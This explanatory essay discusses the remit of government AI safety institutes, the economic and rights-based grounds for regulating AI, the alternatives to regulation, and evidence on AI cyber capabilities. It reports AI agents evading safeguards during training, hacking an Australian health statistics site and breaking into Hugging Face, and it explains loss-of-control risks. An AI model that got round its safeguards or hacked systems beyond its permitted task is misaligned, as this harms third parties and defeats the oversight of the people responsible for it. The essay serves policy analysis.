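# What government AI safety institutes should work on: frontier model risks, other harms and the choice of strategy

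## What AI safety institutes are and what frontier risk means

An AI safety institute is a technical body inside a government that studies and tests the most advanced AI systems and reports its findings to ministers, officials and usually the public. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan founded one in February 2024, and the European Union, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia now have bodies that do some of the same work under various names. The institutes mostly test *models*, which are programs that have learned their behaviour from very large amounts of data. Companies build products such as chatbots and coding assistants around these models. The tests look mainly for a few grave dangers: whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could act against the wishes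 of the people who run it.

Much government work on AI, such as subsidising chips, writing data protection rules and buying software for hospitals, doesn't involve AI safety institutes. The institutes do a small part of the total, and people disagree about whether it is the right part.

### How an institute differs from other public bodies

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes, which it calls the "first wave", with their counterparts elsewhere. The first-wave institutes are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers or general responsibility for AI policy. Their main work is safety evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous capabilities and weak protections. The paper describes three functions built around these evaluations.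 Research produces the tests, standards work turns them into procedures that others can follow, and cooperation gives governments a common way to discuss the results.

Unlike a regulator, an AI safety institute usually cannot set binding rules. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026, describes how the American road safety agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute does only the first part of that job. It can test a model if the company agrees to provide access, but it cannot forbid the model's release. Companies have mostly agreed, and Araujo and colleagues think that government status helped, since a company that refuses a request may then face legislation. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it is a regulator that also does an institute's work.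 As Variengien and Martinet's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains, the Office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

A standards body writes down agreed ways of doing things, usually after long negotiation among firms and experts. An AI safety institute works earlier and more provisionally, before anyone knows what a good test looks like. The two roles overlap, though, and the American institute is part of a standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the institute published a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models, with advice on threat profiles, risk thresholds and protection against theft. Araujo and colleagues count the guide as research that borders on standard-setting, and they record complaints that the institutes duplicate existing bodies.

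Like AI safety institutes, intelligence agencies have technical staff and secrets, and some people have moved between the two. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, served as interim director of the UK institute. But an intelligence agency collects what other people want to hide, while an institute studies a commercial product that its maker has handed over, and normally publishes much of what it learns. Institutes publish by custom more than by law, and one that tests in private and reports only to its superiors becomes rather hard to tell apart from an intelligence unit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June, and the Associated Press found in November that publication had not resumed.

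A university laboratory publishes its work and picks its own questions, but it usually lacks access. Some evaluations draw on classified knowledge, for example of how weapons work, and Variengien and Martinet point out that only authorised government bodies may carry those out. Companies also let the UK's AI Security Institute do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. The institute's website, as of June 2026, lists this access alongside priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities and over £15 million to award in research grants. Few professors have comparable access or resources. In return, the institute's research has to be useful to somebody in government fairly soon, and Araujo and colleagues describe the British and American agendas as empirical and problem-oriented.

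### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, sits in an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. According to Araujo and colleagues, it explicitly ruled out doing research and development and intended to build on other institutes' evaluations. The EU's AI Office opened in early 2024 with a unit for AI safety. Singapore gave the task to its existing Digital Trust Centre. France's institute put more weight on innovation, which led Araujo and colleagues to wonder whether a second wave of institutes with different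 priorities was coming.

In May 2024, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network. Some members, including Australia, joined before they had an institute. By May 2026 Australia had an AI Safety Institute, which had signed an agreement with the British one. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two will share findings on what frontier models can do, work on good practice in evaluation and possibly exchange staff. The same release gives the network's present name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which no longer includes the words "safety" or "institute".

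The British and American institutes have both been renamed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and removed bias and freedom of speech from its list of subjects. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most of the writing about it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

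An institute's label is only a rough guide to its work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had done since the Biden administration created it. Its standing has changed much more than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director four days into his tenure, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers.

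In Britain, the institute's list of tasks has grown. UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published the same day, 30 November, announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards, companies could call on it for independent evaluation, and other countries could draw on its expertise.

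### Powers, money and people

The table sets five bodies side by side. The European and Japanese entries describe 2024 and may have aged.

| Body | Legal powers | Budget | Staff | Stated focus | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No direct regulatory powers (July 2026) | £66m a year (June 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, for governments | AI Security Institute; Transformer |
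| US CAISI | None; no statute sets out its role (July 2026) | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years (July 2026) | Under a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Testing frontier models; voluntary agreements with developers | Transformer; Associated Press |
| EU AI Office | Can request information and apply sanctions (2024) | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Not stated | Enforcing the AI Act; codes of practice; evaluations | Araujo and colleagues; Variengien and Martinet |
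| Japan AISI | None (2024) | Unclear (2024) | Not stated | Surveys of AI safety, evaluation methods, standards | Araujo and colleagues |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Tracking frontier capabilities, cyber attack among them (May 2026) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. These figures can both be right, because the first counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year, and the second adds half of the loan, which makes about $15 million. Either way, the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million. The United States has most of the leading AI companies but spends far less on checking their models than Britain, which has few of them.

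Both budgets may be about to rise. According to a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, UK AISI received £240 million in 2025, which would last somewhat under four years at £66 million a year. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is a lump sum, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would also raise CAISI's funding, but only to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed.

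Other public bodies also work on AI risks. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, puts the security part of the autumn 2026 AI package at more than £415 million. UK AISI gets £120 million of that, a little under 30%. A national biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory gets £165 million, and the rest pays for a cyber defence scheme and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a separate budget of £10 million a year for work on jobs. In the US, NIST planned in 2024 to evaluate models under a programme on the risks and impacts of AI that was separate from the institute. So a risk that an institute doesn't work on may be covered by another public body, or by nobody.

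### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Governments adopted the term in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at the 2023 summit. The Declaration, as quoted by Araujo and colleagues, describes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the comparison is with today's models, a model can leave the frontier without changing, when better ones come out. The Declaration also includes some narrow AI, built for one kind of task, if its capabilities could cause harm and are just as advanced, though people who use the term now tend to forget this.

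An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK institute's early evaluations, from 2024, tested whether models could help with cyber attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions on their own, and whether users could "jailbreak" them, meaning use prompts to get around their restrictions. *Safeguards* are those restrictions, which include refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Capability needs to be distinguished from safeguards because a model may be able to help with something dangerous but refuse, and the danger then depends on how hard it is to get past the refusal.

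*Uplift* is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Someone who has already tried a task is no longer new to it, so experimenters compare two similar groups instead of testing the same people twice. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 35 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook may give no uplift if the beginners could have read the textbook themselves.

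*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop or reverse. The term covers incidents such as one AFP mentions from September 2026, when an OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. It also covers a more extreme possibility that worries the British government, that AI systems could build their own successors with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes UK AISI's directors, who think capabilities could advance faster than the means of overseeing them but remain "highly uncertain".

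An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or shut an account. Once an open model's weights are released, people can run it on their own machines and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Open models are also fairly close to the frontier. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

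A *frontier risk* is a severe risk that arises from what frontier models can do. The usual examples are cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

### Three readings of "focus on frontier model risks"

That definition requires both a severe risk and a model at the frontier. People who say that institutes should focus on frontier model risks often have only one of these conditions in mind, or a third idea about where institutes should look. Much of the disagreement seems to come from these different meanings.

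On the *capability* reading, an institute should study anything the most capable models might do, whether or not it is grave, because new models are the most likely to do something unexpected. Variengien and Martinet stress how hard it is to predict the limits of a new model's abilities, and they quote the UK institute's original mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

On the *severity* reading, an institute should study catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill thousands of people, whether they come from new or old models.

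On the *model-level* reading, the phrase marks a division of labour in which the institute examines the model, and existing regulators of medicine, banking or employment examine the products that firms build on it. Araujo and colleagues rely on a similar division when they say that sectoral agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects across the economy. This division has become harder to maintain because companies now sell agents, which are models equipped with tools that carry out many steps unsupervised. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who checks every step would find. Testing the model without its tools would not reveal the mistake either.

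A brand-new model that can plan a cyber attack on a power grid poses a frontier risk under every reading of the term. The readings lead to different answers in less clear cases, such as these four hypothetical ones.

An older open-weight model that helps somebody make a pathogen would be a top priority under the severity reading, but out of scope under the capability reading, since a dozen newer models may have overtaken it. The case fits the model-level reading well because it requires no product, only the weights and a person with a computer. A defender of the capability reading could reasonably reply that the institute should have caught the danger when this model, or a closed model of similar ability, was new. If open models follow within months, tests at the frontier give early warning of what everybody will soon have. (UK AISI measured that lag for cyber tasks, and it may differ for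 biology.) But released weights can't be recalled, so someone still has to deal with the model, and under a strict capability reading that would not be the institute's job.

A voice-cloning tool that criminals use for fraud does only one thing, and it may be cheap and a few years old. If it is the best voice cloner in the world, it would count as frontier AI under the forgotten clause about narrow AI, though few people who talk about frontier models mean tools like this. No single fraud is catastrophic, but the total damage from many might exceed that of one bad cyber attack. Anyone who defines frontier risk by severity must therefore decide whether many small losses can count as one large one. An institute could test, for example, whether the tool checks that the speaker has consented, but much of the remedy lies with banks and telephone companies, which already have regulators.

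A frontier chatbot that shifts its users' political opinions counts as a frontier risk under the capability reading. The UK's AI Security Institute has run large experiments on the persuasive power of conversational AI and published them in *Science*. The severity reading gives no clear answer. The harm would be gradual and kill nobody, yet a change in how a whole electorate makes up its mind could be about as serious as anything on the list. Experiments can measure how much a model changes people's opinions in a conversation, but its effect on a country depends on the product, how many people use it and for what, and the instructions the company has given it.

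The last example is a hiring system, built on a frontier model, that ranks applicants and unfairly marks down some groups. On a literal version of the capability reading, it counts because it contains a frontier model. But an older, weaker model could discriminate just as well, which suggests that the capability reading should cover only risks caused by the new capability. That stricter test excludes the hiring system. The severity reading also excludes it, however much the harm matters to the people who lose the job. On the model-level reading, most of the problem belongs to an employment or equality regulator, because the unfairness depends on the employer's criteria, the pool of applicants and how the recruiter uses the ranking. An institute could still test the model on its own with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and pass on the results.

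UK AISI's work is already broader than the term "frontier risk" suggests, and it does not consistently follow any one reading of the term. Its published research areas include cyber misuse and the autonomy of AI systems, which fit all three readings. They also include AI's influence on people's views, which fits the severity reading poorly, and "societal resilience" as AI spreads through critical sectors, which has little to do with the model itself.

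Should a government's AI safety institute spend most of its people and money on severe risks from the most capable models, or should it also take on fraud, unfair decisions and slower political harms? The answer depends on what justifies state action on AI risks when companies, courts and insurers also deal with risks, and on how to rank dangers when a few have hardly ever happened and others happen every day. An institute can also choose the right risk and address it badly, so it ​has to decide whether testing, research, standards, resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model caused it) or regulation would do the most good. Institutes have to make these choices because even the best-funded one has technical staff in the low hundreds at most.

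## When AI risks justify government action

A company that buys a poor chatbot and loses customers has mostly harmed itself, and few people would want the government to step in. Before a state spends public money on an AI risk or limits what developers may do, someone has to explain why companies, customers and courts won't handle the risk well enough on their own. Three common explanations describe market failures, and two others concern what a state owes its residents.

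### Grounds for acting

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI benefited from the test while another company suffered the break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better containment costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, only $5 million of which would fall on the developer. The containment is worth buying for society as a whole, but the developer would lose $5 million by buying it. This argument for government action applies to harm to strangers, such as cyber attacks, released pathogens and fraud against people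 who never chose to use AI. It doesn't apply to losses that developers bear themselves or that customers knowingly accept, and it gets weaker where courts already make the developer pay.

A *public good* is something that everyone can use once it exists and that nobody can easily charge for. Knowledge about AI risks is often a public good. An experiment on how much a model helps beginners do laboratory work is expensive, and the results help rival developers and foreign governments as much as whoever paid, so companies have too little reason to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help society reduce its uncertainty about the risks. The public-good argument supports government work on test methods, threat studies and incident statistics. It doesn't apply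 to knowledge that a firm can sell, such as how well a model processes insurance claims, and it is weak for secret results. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks, which have to be justified on security grounds because outsiders can't use them.

*Information asymmetry* means that one side of a deal knows much more than the other. Dean Ball, a policy writer wary of AI regulation, gives a hypothetical example in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. A hospital's chief technology officer wants an AI system to update health records but has many questions about its reliability, and the hospital regulator can't define a good job either. If buyers can't tell careful products from careless ones, they won't pay extra for the careful ones, and careful sellers lose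 out. Independent tests can expose these hidden defects, but they don't stop a criminal who picks a model because he knows exactly what it can do.

A government's duty to protect *physical security* doesn't depend on a market failure. Ball sees little point in having a government that doesn't assess and reduce dangers such as biological attacks and wide-scale cyber attacks. This duty covers most frontier risks but not algorithmic bias or misinformation, and Ball complains that the Biden administration made "AI safety" hopelessly broad by including them. Even a chemistry textbook poses some danger, so the state still has to decide how probable and how grave a threat must be before it acts.

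A state also has to protect *rights*, even when violating them would make most people better off. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same finances. Shareholders may profit and most customers may get cheaper loans, but the rejected applicants still have a complaint. Discrimination and unlawful surveillance violate rights whether the system is old or new, so this reason for government action applies to far more than frontier models. A model that merely performs poorly, however, violates nobody's rights. Rights also limit what a state may do about the other risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that restricting who may possess powerful models would seriously endanger personal liberty.

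Some risks fall under several grounds for government action. If a developer's agents escape its control, they threaten physical security and harm third parties. The developer suffers too, so it has some reason to prevent the escape, but less than everyone at risk has combined.

### Five tasks for the state

Government action can mean *measuring* what models do, *advising* ministers, companies and the public, *funding* research or defences, *setting rules*, and *enforcing* them with inspections, fines or bans. Measuring requires only staff and access to models, but a ban overrides other people's decisions, so it needs a stronger justification.

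| Ground | Tasks it supports most directly | What a case for binding rules still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Setting and enforcing rules | Reasons to think that damages paid afterwards won't deter the harm |
| Public good | Measuring, funding | A different ground, because publishing the knowledge already supplies the good |
| Information asymmetry | Measuring, advising | Evidence that informed buyers still can't protect themselves |
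| Physical security | Potentially all five | Evidence that the threat is serious and that the rule would reach whoever poses it |
| Rights | Setting and enforcing rules | A definable wrong that existing law doesn't already forbid |

Test errors are also a bigger problem for enforcing than for measuring. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. An adviser can use that result, because developers have 28 models to examine closely instead of 200. But if an official banned all 28, about two-thirds of the banned models would be harmless.

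American politicians are now debating whether the government should move from measuring AI risks to enforcing safeguards. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares the June order with a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and officials get no power to license models. Gottheimer's bill would make the review compulsory and generally require developers to carry out the recommendations of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, before deployment. Security is the rationale for both measures, but to justify the bill, Gottheimer also has to show that companies would refuse or ignore voluntary reviews and that the agency's advice is good enough to justify delaying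 a release.

### The case for restraint

One can accept all of these grounds and still want governments to hold back, because governments fail too. They often lack the necessary knowledge. Ball thinks that most policymakers know which harms they want to avoid but can't describe what compliance would look like. A rule written without that knowledge may lock in the wrong practice. California's bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computing power to answer each question. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Regulators could update such a threshold, but they would have to keep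 deciding what to count, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

However, developers also lack knowledge. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that companies discovered virtually all of the summer's misbehaving agents only after the fact. This weakens the argument for leaving the decision to developers because they know best, though it doesn't mean officials know more. Waiting also carries risks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) praise the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, but worry that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

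Another argument for restraint is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. AI is vulnerable to this. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and these firms employ much of the expertise, while the government has little of its own. Large developers may even welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford. But firms can have even more influence over a voluntary scheme. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended adding government and civil society to the process. Openness would also help prevent capture. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing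 models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the reviewers.

Regulation also imposes compliance costs. Tasioulas reports in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that Vice-President Vance warned at the 2025 summit that "excessive regulation" could squander AI's opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas bill HB 1709, which applied a form of civil rights law to AI. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball also cites an estimate that paperwork of this kind adds 5–17% to the cost of corporate AI use in the European Union. That is a serious cost for a hospital or a small manufacturer, but the estimate concerns companies that use AI, so we can't infer much from it about a rule confined to ten developers.

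### Alternatives to detailed regulation

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. This deals with the externality directly, without requiring officials to know in advance how to make a model safe. An insurer that expects to pay may also demand precautions and charge careless developers more. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's task force on AI, took a similar view of AI products that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted in MeriTalk, 2026).

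But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, so it has reason to treat the risk as a tenth of its real size. Insurance would close the gap only if someone covered the whole trillion, and insurers have no record of such losses to base a price on. Courts also need to know who is responsible, and after an attack with an open-weight model, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability therefore works best for frequent, traceable and moderate harms, and frontier risks are nearly the opposite. The SAFE AI Act would combine developer liability with government safety standards.

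Another proposal would have the state license private auditors, whom developers then hire. California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and two of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare rely on independent verification organisations. Private firms can pay specialists more than a ministry can, and they can compete to develop better methods. But an auditor has a motive to please the developer that pays it, and the state can only withdraw a bad auditor's licence if it can recognise a bad audit. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His objection is strong for weapons risks, but clearances matter less for checking whether a developer contains its agents.

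Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers as companies, with less emphasis on their individual models or how those are used. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what duties would follow, which could range from regular disclosure of new capabilities to inspections like those at nuclear plants. They argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators can approve each drug because it changes little after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. Similarly, an AI developer may let a foreign state steal an algorithm, overlook a saboteur on its staff or run dozens of small models together, and testing any one model would not reveal these problems.

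The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, illustrates the problem. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which inspired the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

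Developers could try to avoid a company-level spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard such arrangements in company, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. But they admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, beyond continuing to watch the frontier and investing heavily in protecting infrastructure. This weakness already matters, because the best open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

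In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should focus on resilience. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the better defence may be the recipient's email filter. Restricting powerful models to a few organisations would, in their view, be hard to enforce and would leave society more vulnerable if the restrictions failed. They want governments to strengthen defences that work whatever the source of an attack, and to reduce uncertainty through research and incident reporting.

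The incidents of 2026 are a problem for part of this view. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own test, so the break-in did not depend on organisations such as hospitals or banks adopting AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure and that no catastrophe followed. Resilience also seems to work better against some threats than others. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws before an attacker does, while a new vaccine takes months even when the science goes well. Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, so the state would still have plenty to measure under this view.

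The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves most of the work to AI companies. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The signatories thought it might make sense to turn these steps into law "as the technology evolves". Until then the promises are only "morally binding", as Trump put it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and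 to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

A voluntary accord is quick to sign and easy to revise, which is an advantage if early rules are likely to be wrong. But the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies may define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Sanger points out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs, and that President Biden obtained similar promises from many of the same firms in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, told Sanger that the administration had known they would not be enough. The December deadlines make the Accord easier to check, but a company that misses one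 still faces no penalty. Outside audits might reduce the information asymmetry if the auditors publish their findings, but the externality remains because each company still decides how much to spend on protecting strangers.

### A sceptic's argument for state testing

Ball thinks onerous restrictions on models could backfire even if the catastrophic risks are real. But he wanted the US institute to survive the 2025 change of president and get more money. He thinks the government needs to understand the dangers to physical safety before it can sensibly discuss what to do about them, and that restricting AI development is only one option. The institute already had technical staff and agreements with developers, and its lack of regulatory powers removed most of his worries about how such bodies go wrong.

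Ball answers those who call the dangers science fiction by citing the companies' own documents. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Ball argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must explain why both companies are wrong or lying. That is somewhat easier than he suggests, since a company can profit from making its product sound powerful. But if the companies' claims are unreliable, the case for independent testing is stronger.

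Ball also expects testing to make regulation cheaper. With a good test, a regulator can replace a vague requirement with a measurable one, and the hospital no longer has to write a long report in the hope of complying. He thinks the institute could publish free tools and guidelines, and perhaps pay for some industry tests, so that private organisations could build the rest.

A firmer opponent of regulation may suspect that measuring leads to rules, because a government that has called a model dangerous will find it hard to do nothing. Support for compulsory rules did grow after the June order, and by November 2026 both parties had members who favored them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That summer's break-ins probably contributed more to this growth than any government test result.

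## The evidence on cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The public evidence on frontier risks is uneven. Criminals already use AI in cyber attacks, so investigators can compare what models do in tests with what happens on real networks. No known biological attack has depended on a frontier model, so researchers measure how well models answer questions and how well beginners do harmless laboratory work with a model's help. The evidence on loss of control consists of tests, some incidents in which AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

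Many of the test results come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published after the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. For most tests, the institute ran each model ten times on each task and plotted the best score so far against the model's release date. It mostly doesn't name the models, and it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the work. The institute also asks readers not to treat its trends as a forecast, but people who quote them often do.

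### Cyber attacks

UK AISI measures AI models' progress in hacking by the length of the tasks they can complete. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and the institute works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without human help. This length rose from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the real doubling time may have been shorter.

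According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over two years, task length grows 8-fold if it doubles every eight months and about 28-fold if it doubles every five. But an estimate that falls this much in a few months must depend heavily on the newest models, so a couple of unusually good ones could make a temporary jump look like a new trend.

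The measure has other weaknesses. The task lengths are experts' guesses, and the test tasks have clear goals and known solutions, which real attacks may not. It is also hard to judge how dangerous a 50% success rate is. If an attacker can make five independent attempts with no penalty for failure, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time, but on a closely monitored network the first failure may set off an alarm.

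The institute also sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed 50% of them on average. In the second quarter of 2025, a model for the first time completed an expert-level task, which usually needs more than ten years of experience.

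These scores probably understate what a determined team could achieve. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one model's *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. With the better scaffolding, the model also needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate, so the same attack would be much cheaper.

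#### The simulated network

Breaking into an organisation takes many steps in the right order, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the sequence. UK AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, networks of computers that imitate a target. Models performed poorly on them in 2025. The institute published scores for the first three of nine stages in one range, each tested separately, and models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two.

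That changed in April 2026, when UK AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. On its website, the institute describes the gains on multi-step simulations as significant, compared with "continued improvement" on separate hacking puzzles. The British government cited the institute's analysis of Mythos in a letter to business leaders that month, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

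Three complete runs show that a model can carry out the whole sequence, which critics could reasonably doubt a few months earlier. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a real target. The range had no active defenders watching the network, closing accounts or disconnecting machines. It also lacked much of the defensive software that companies use, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have alerted a security team. The range may resemble the network of a small firm with old software and no security staff, but it does not resemble a bank's.

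#### Attacks outside the laboratory

International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools, and the model plans steps, examines the results and adapts the next attempt. Some of these attacks took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold in a system. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses, and the NCSC did not think the tools let attackers do anything that ordinary criminals could not do before.

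The NCSC's findings only partly match the test results. The range tests suggest that models are becoming able to carry out long attacks alone, whereas the NCSC describes models making familiar attacks more common. Both could be true if criminals lag behind the frontier, or if they do not need advanced methods because so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched. The NCSC's findings are therefore good evidence that AI increases the number of attacks, but weak evidence that it makes them more sophisticated.

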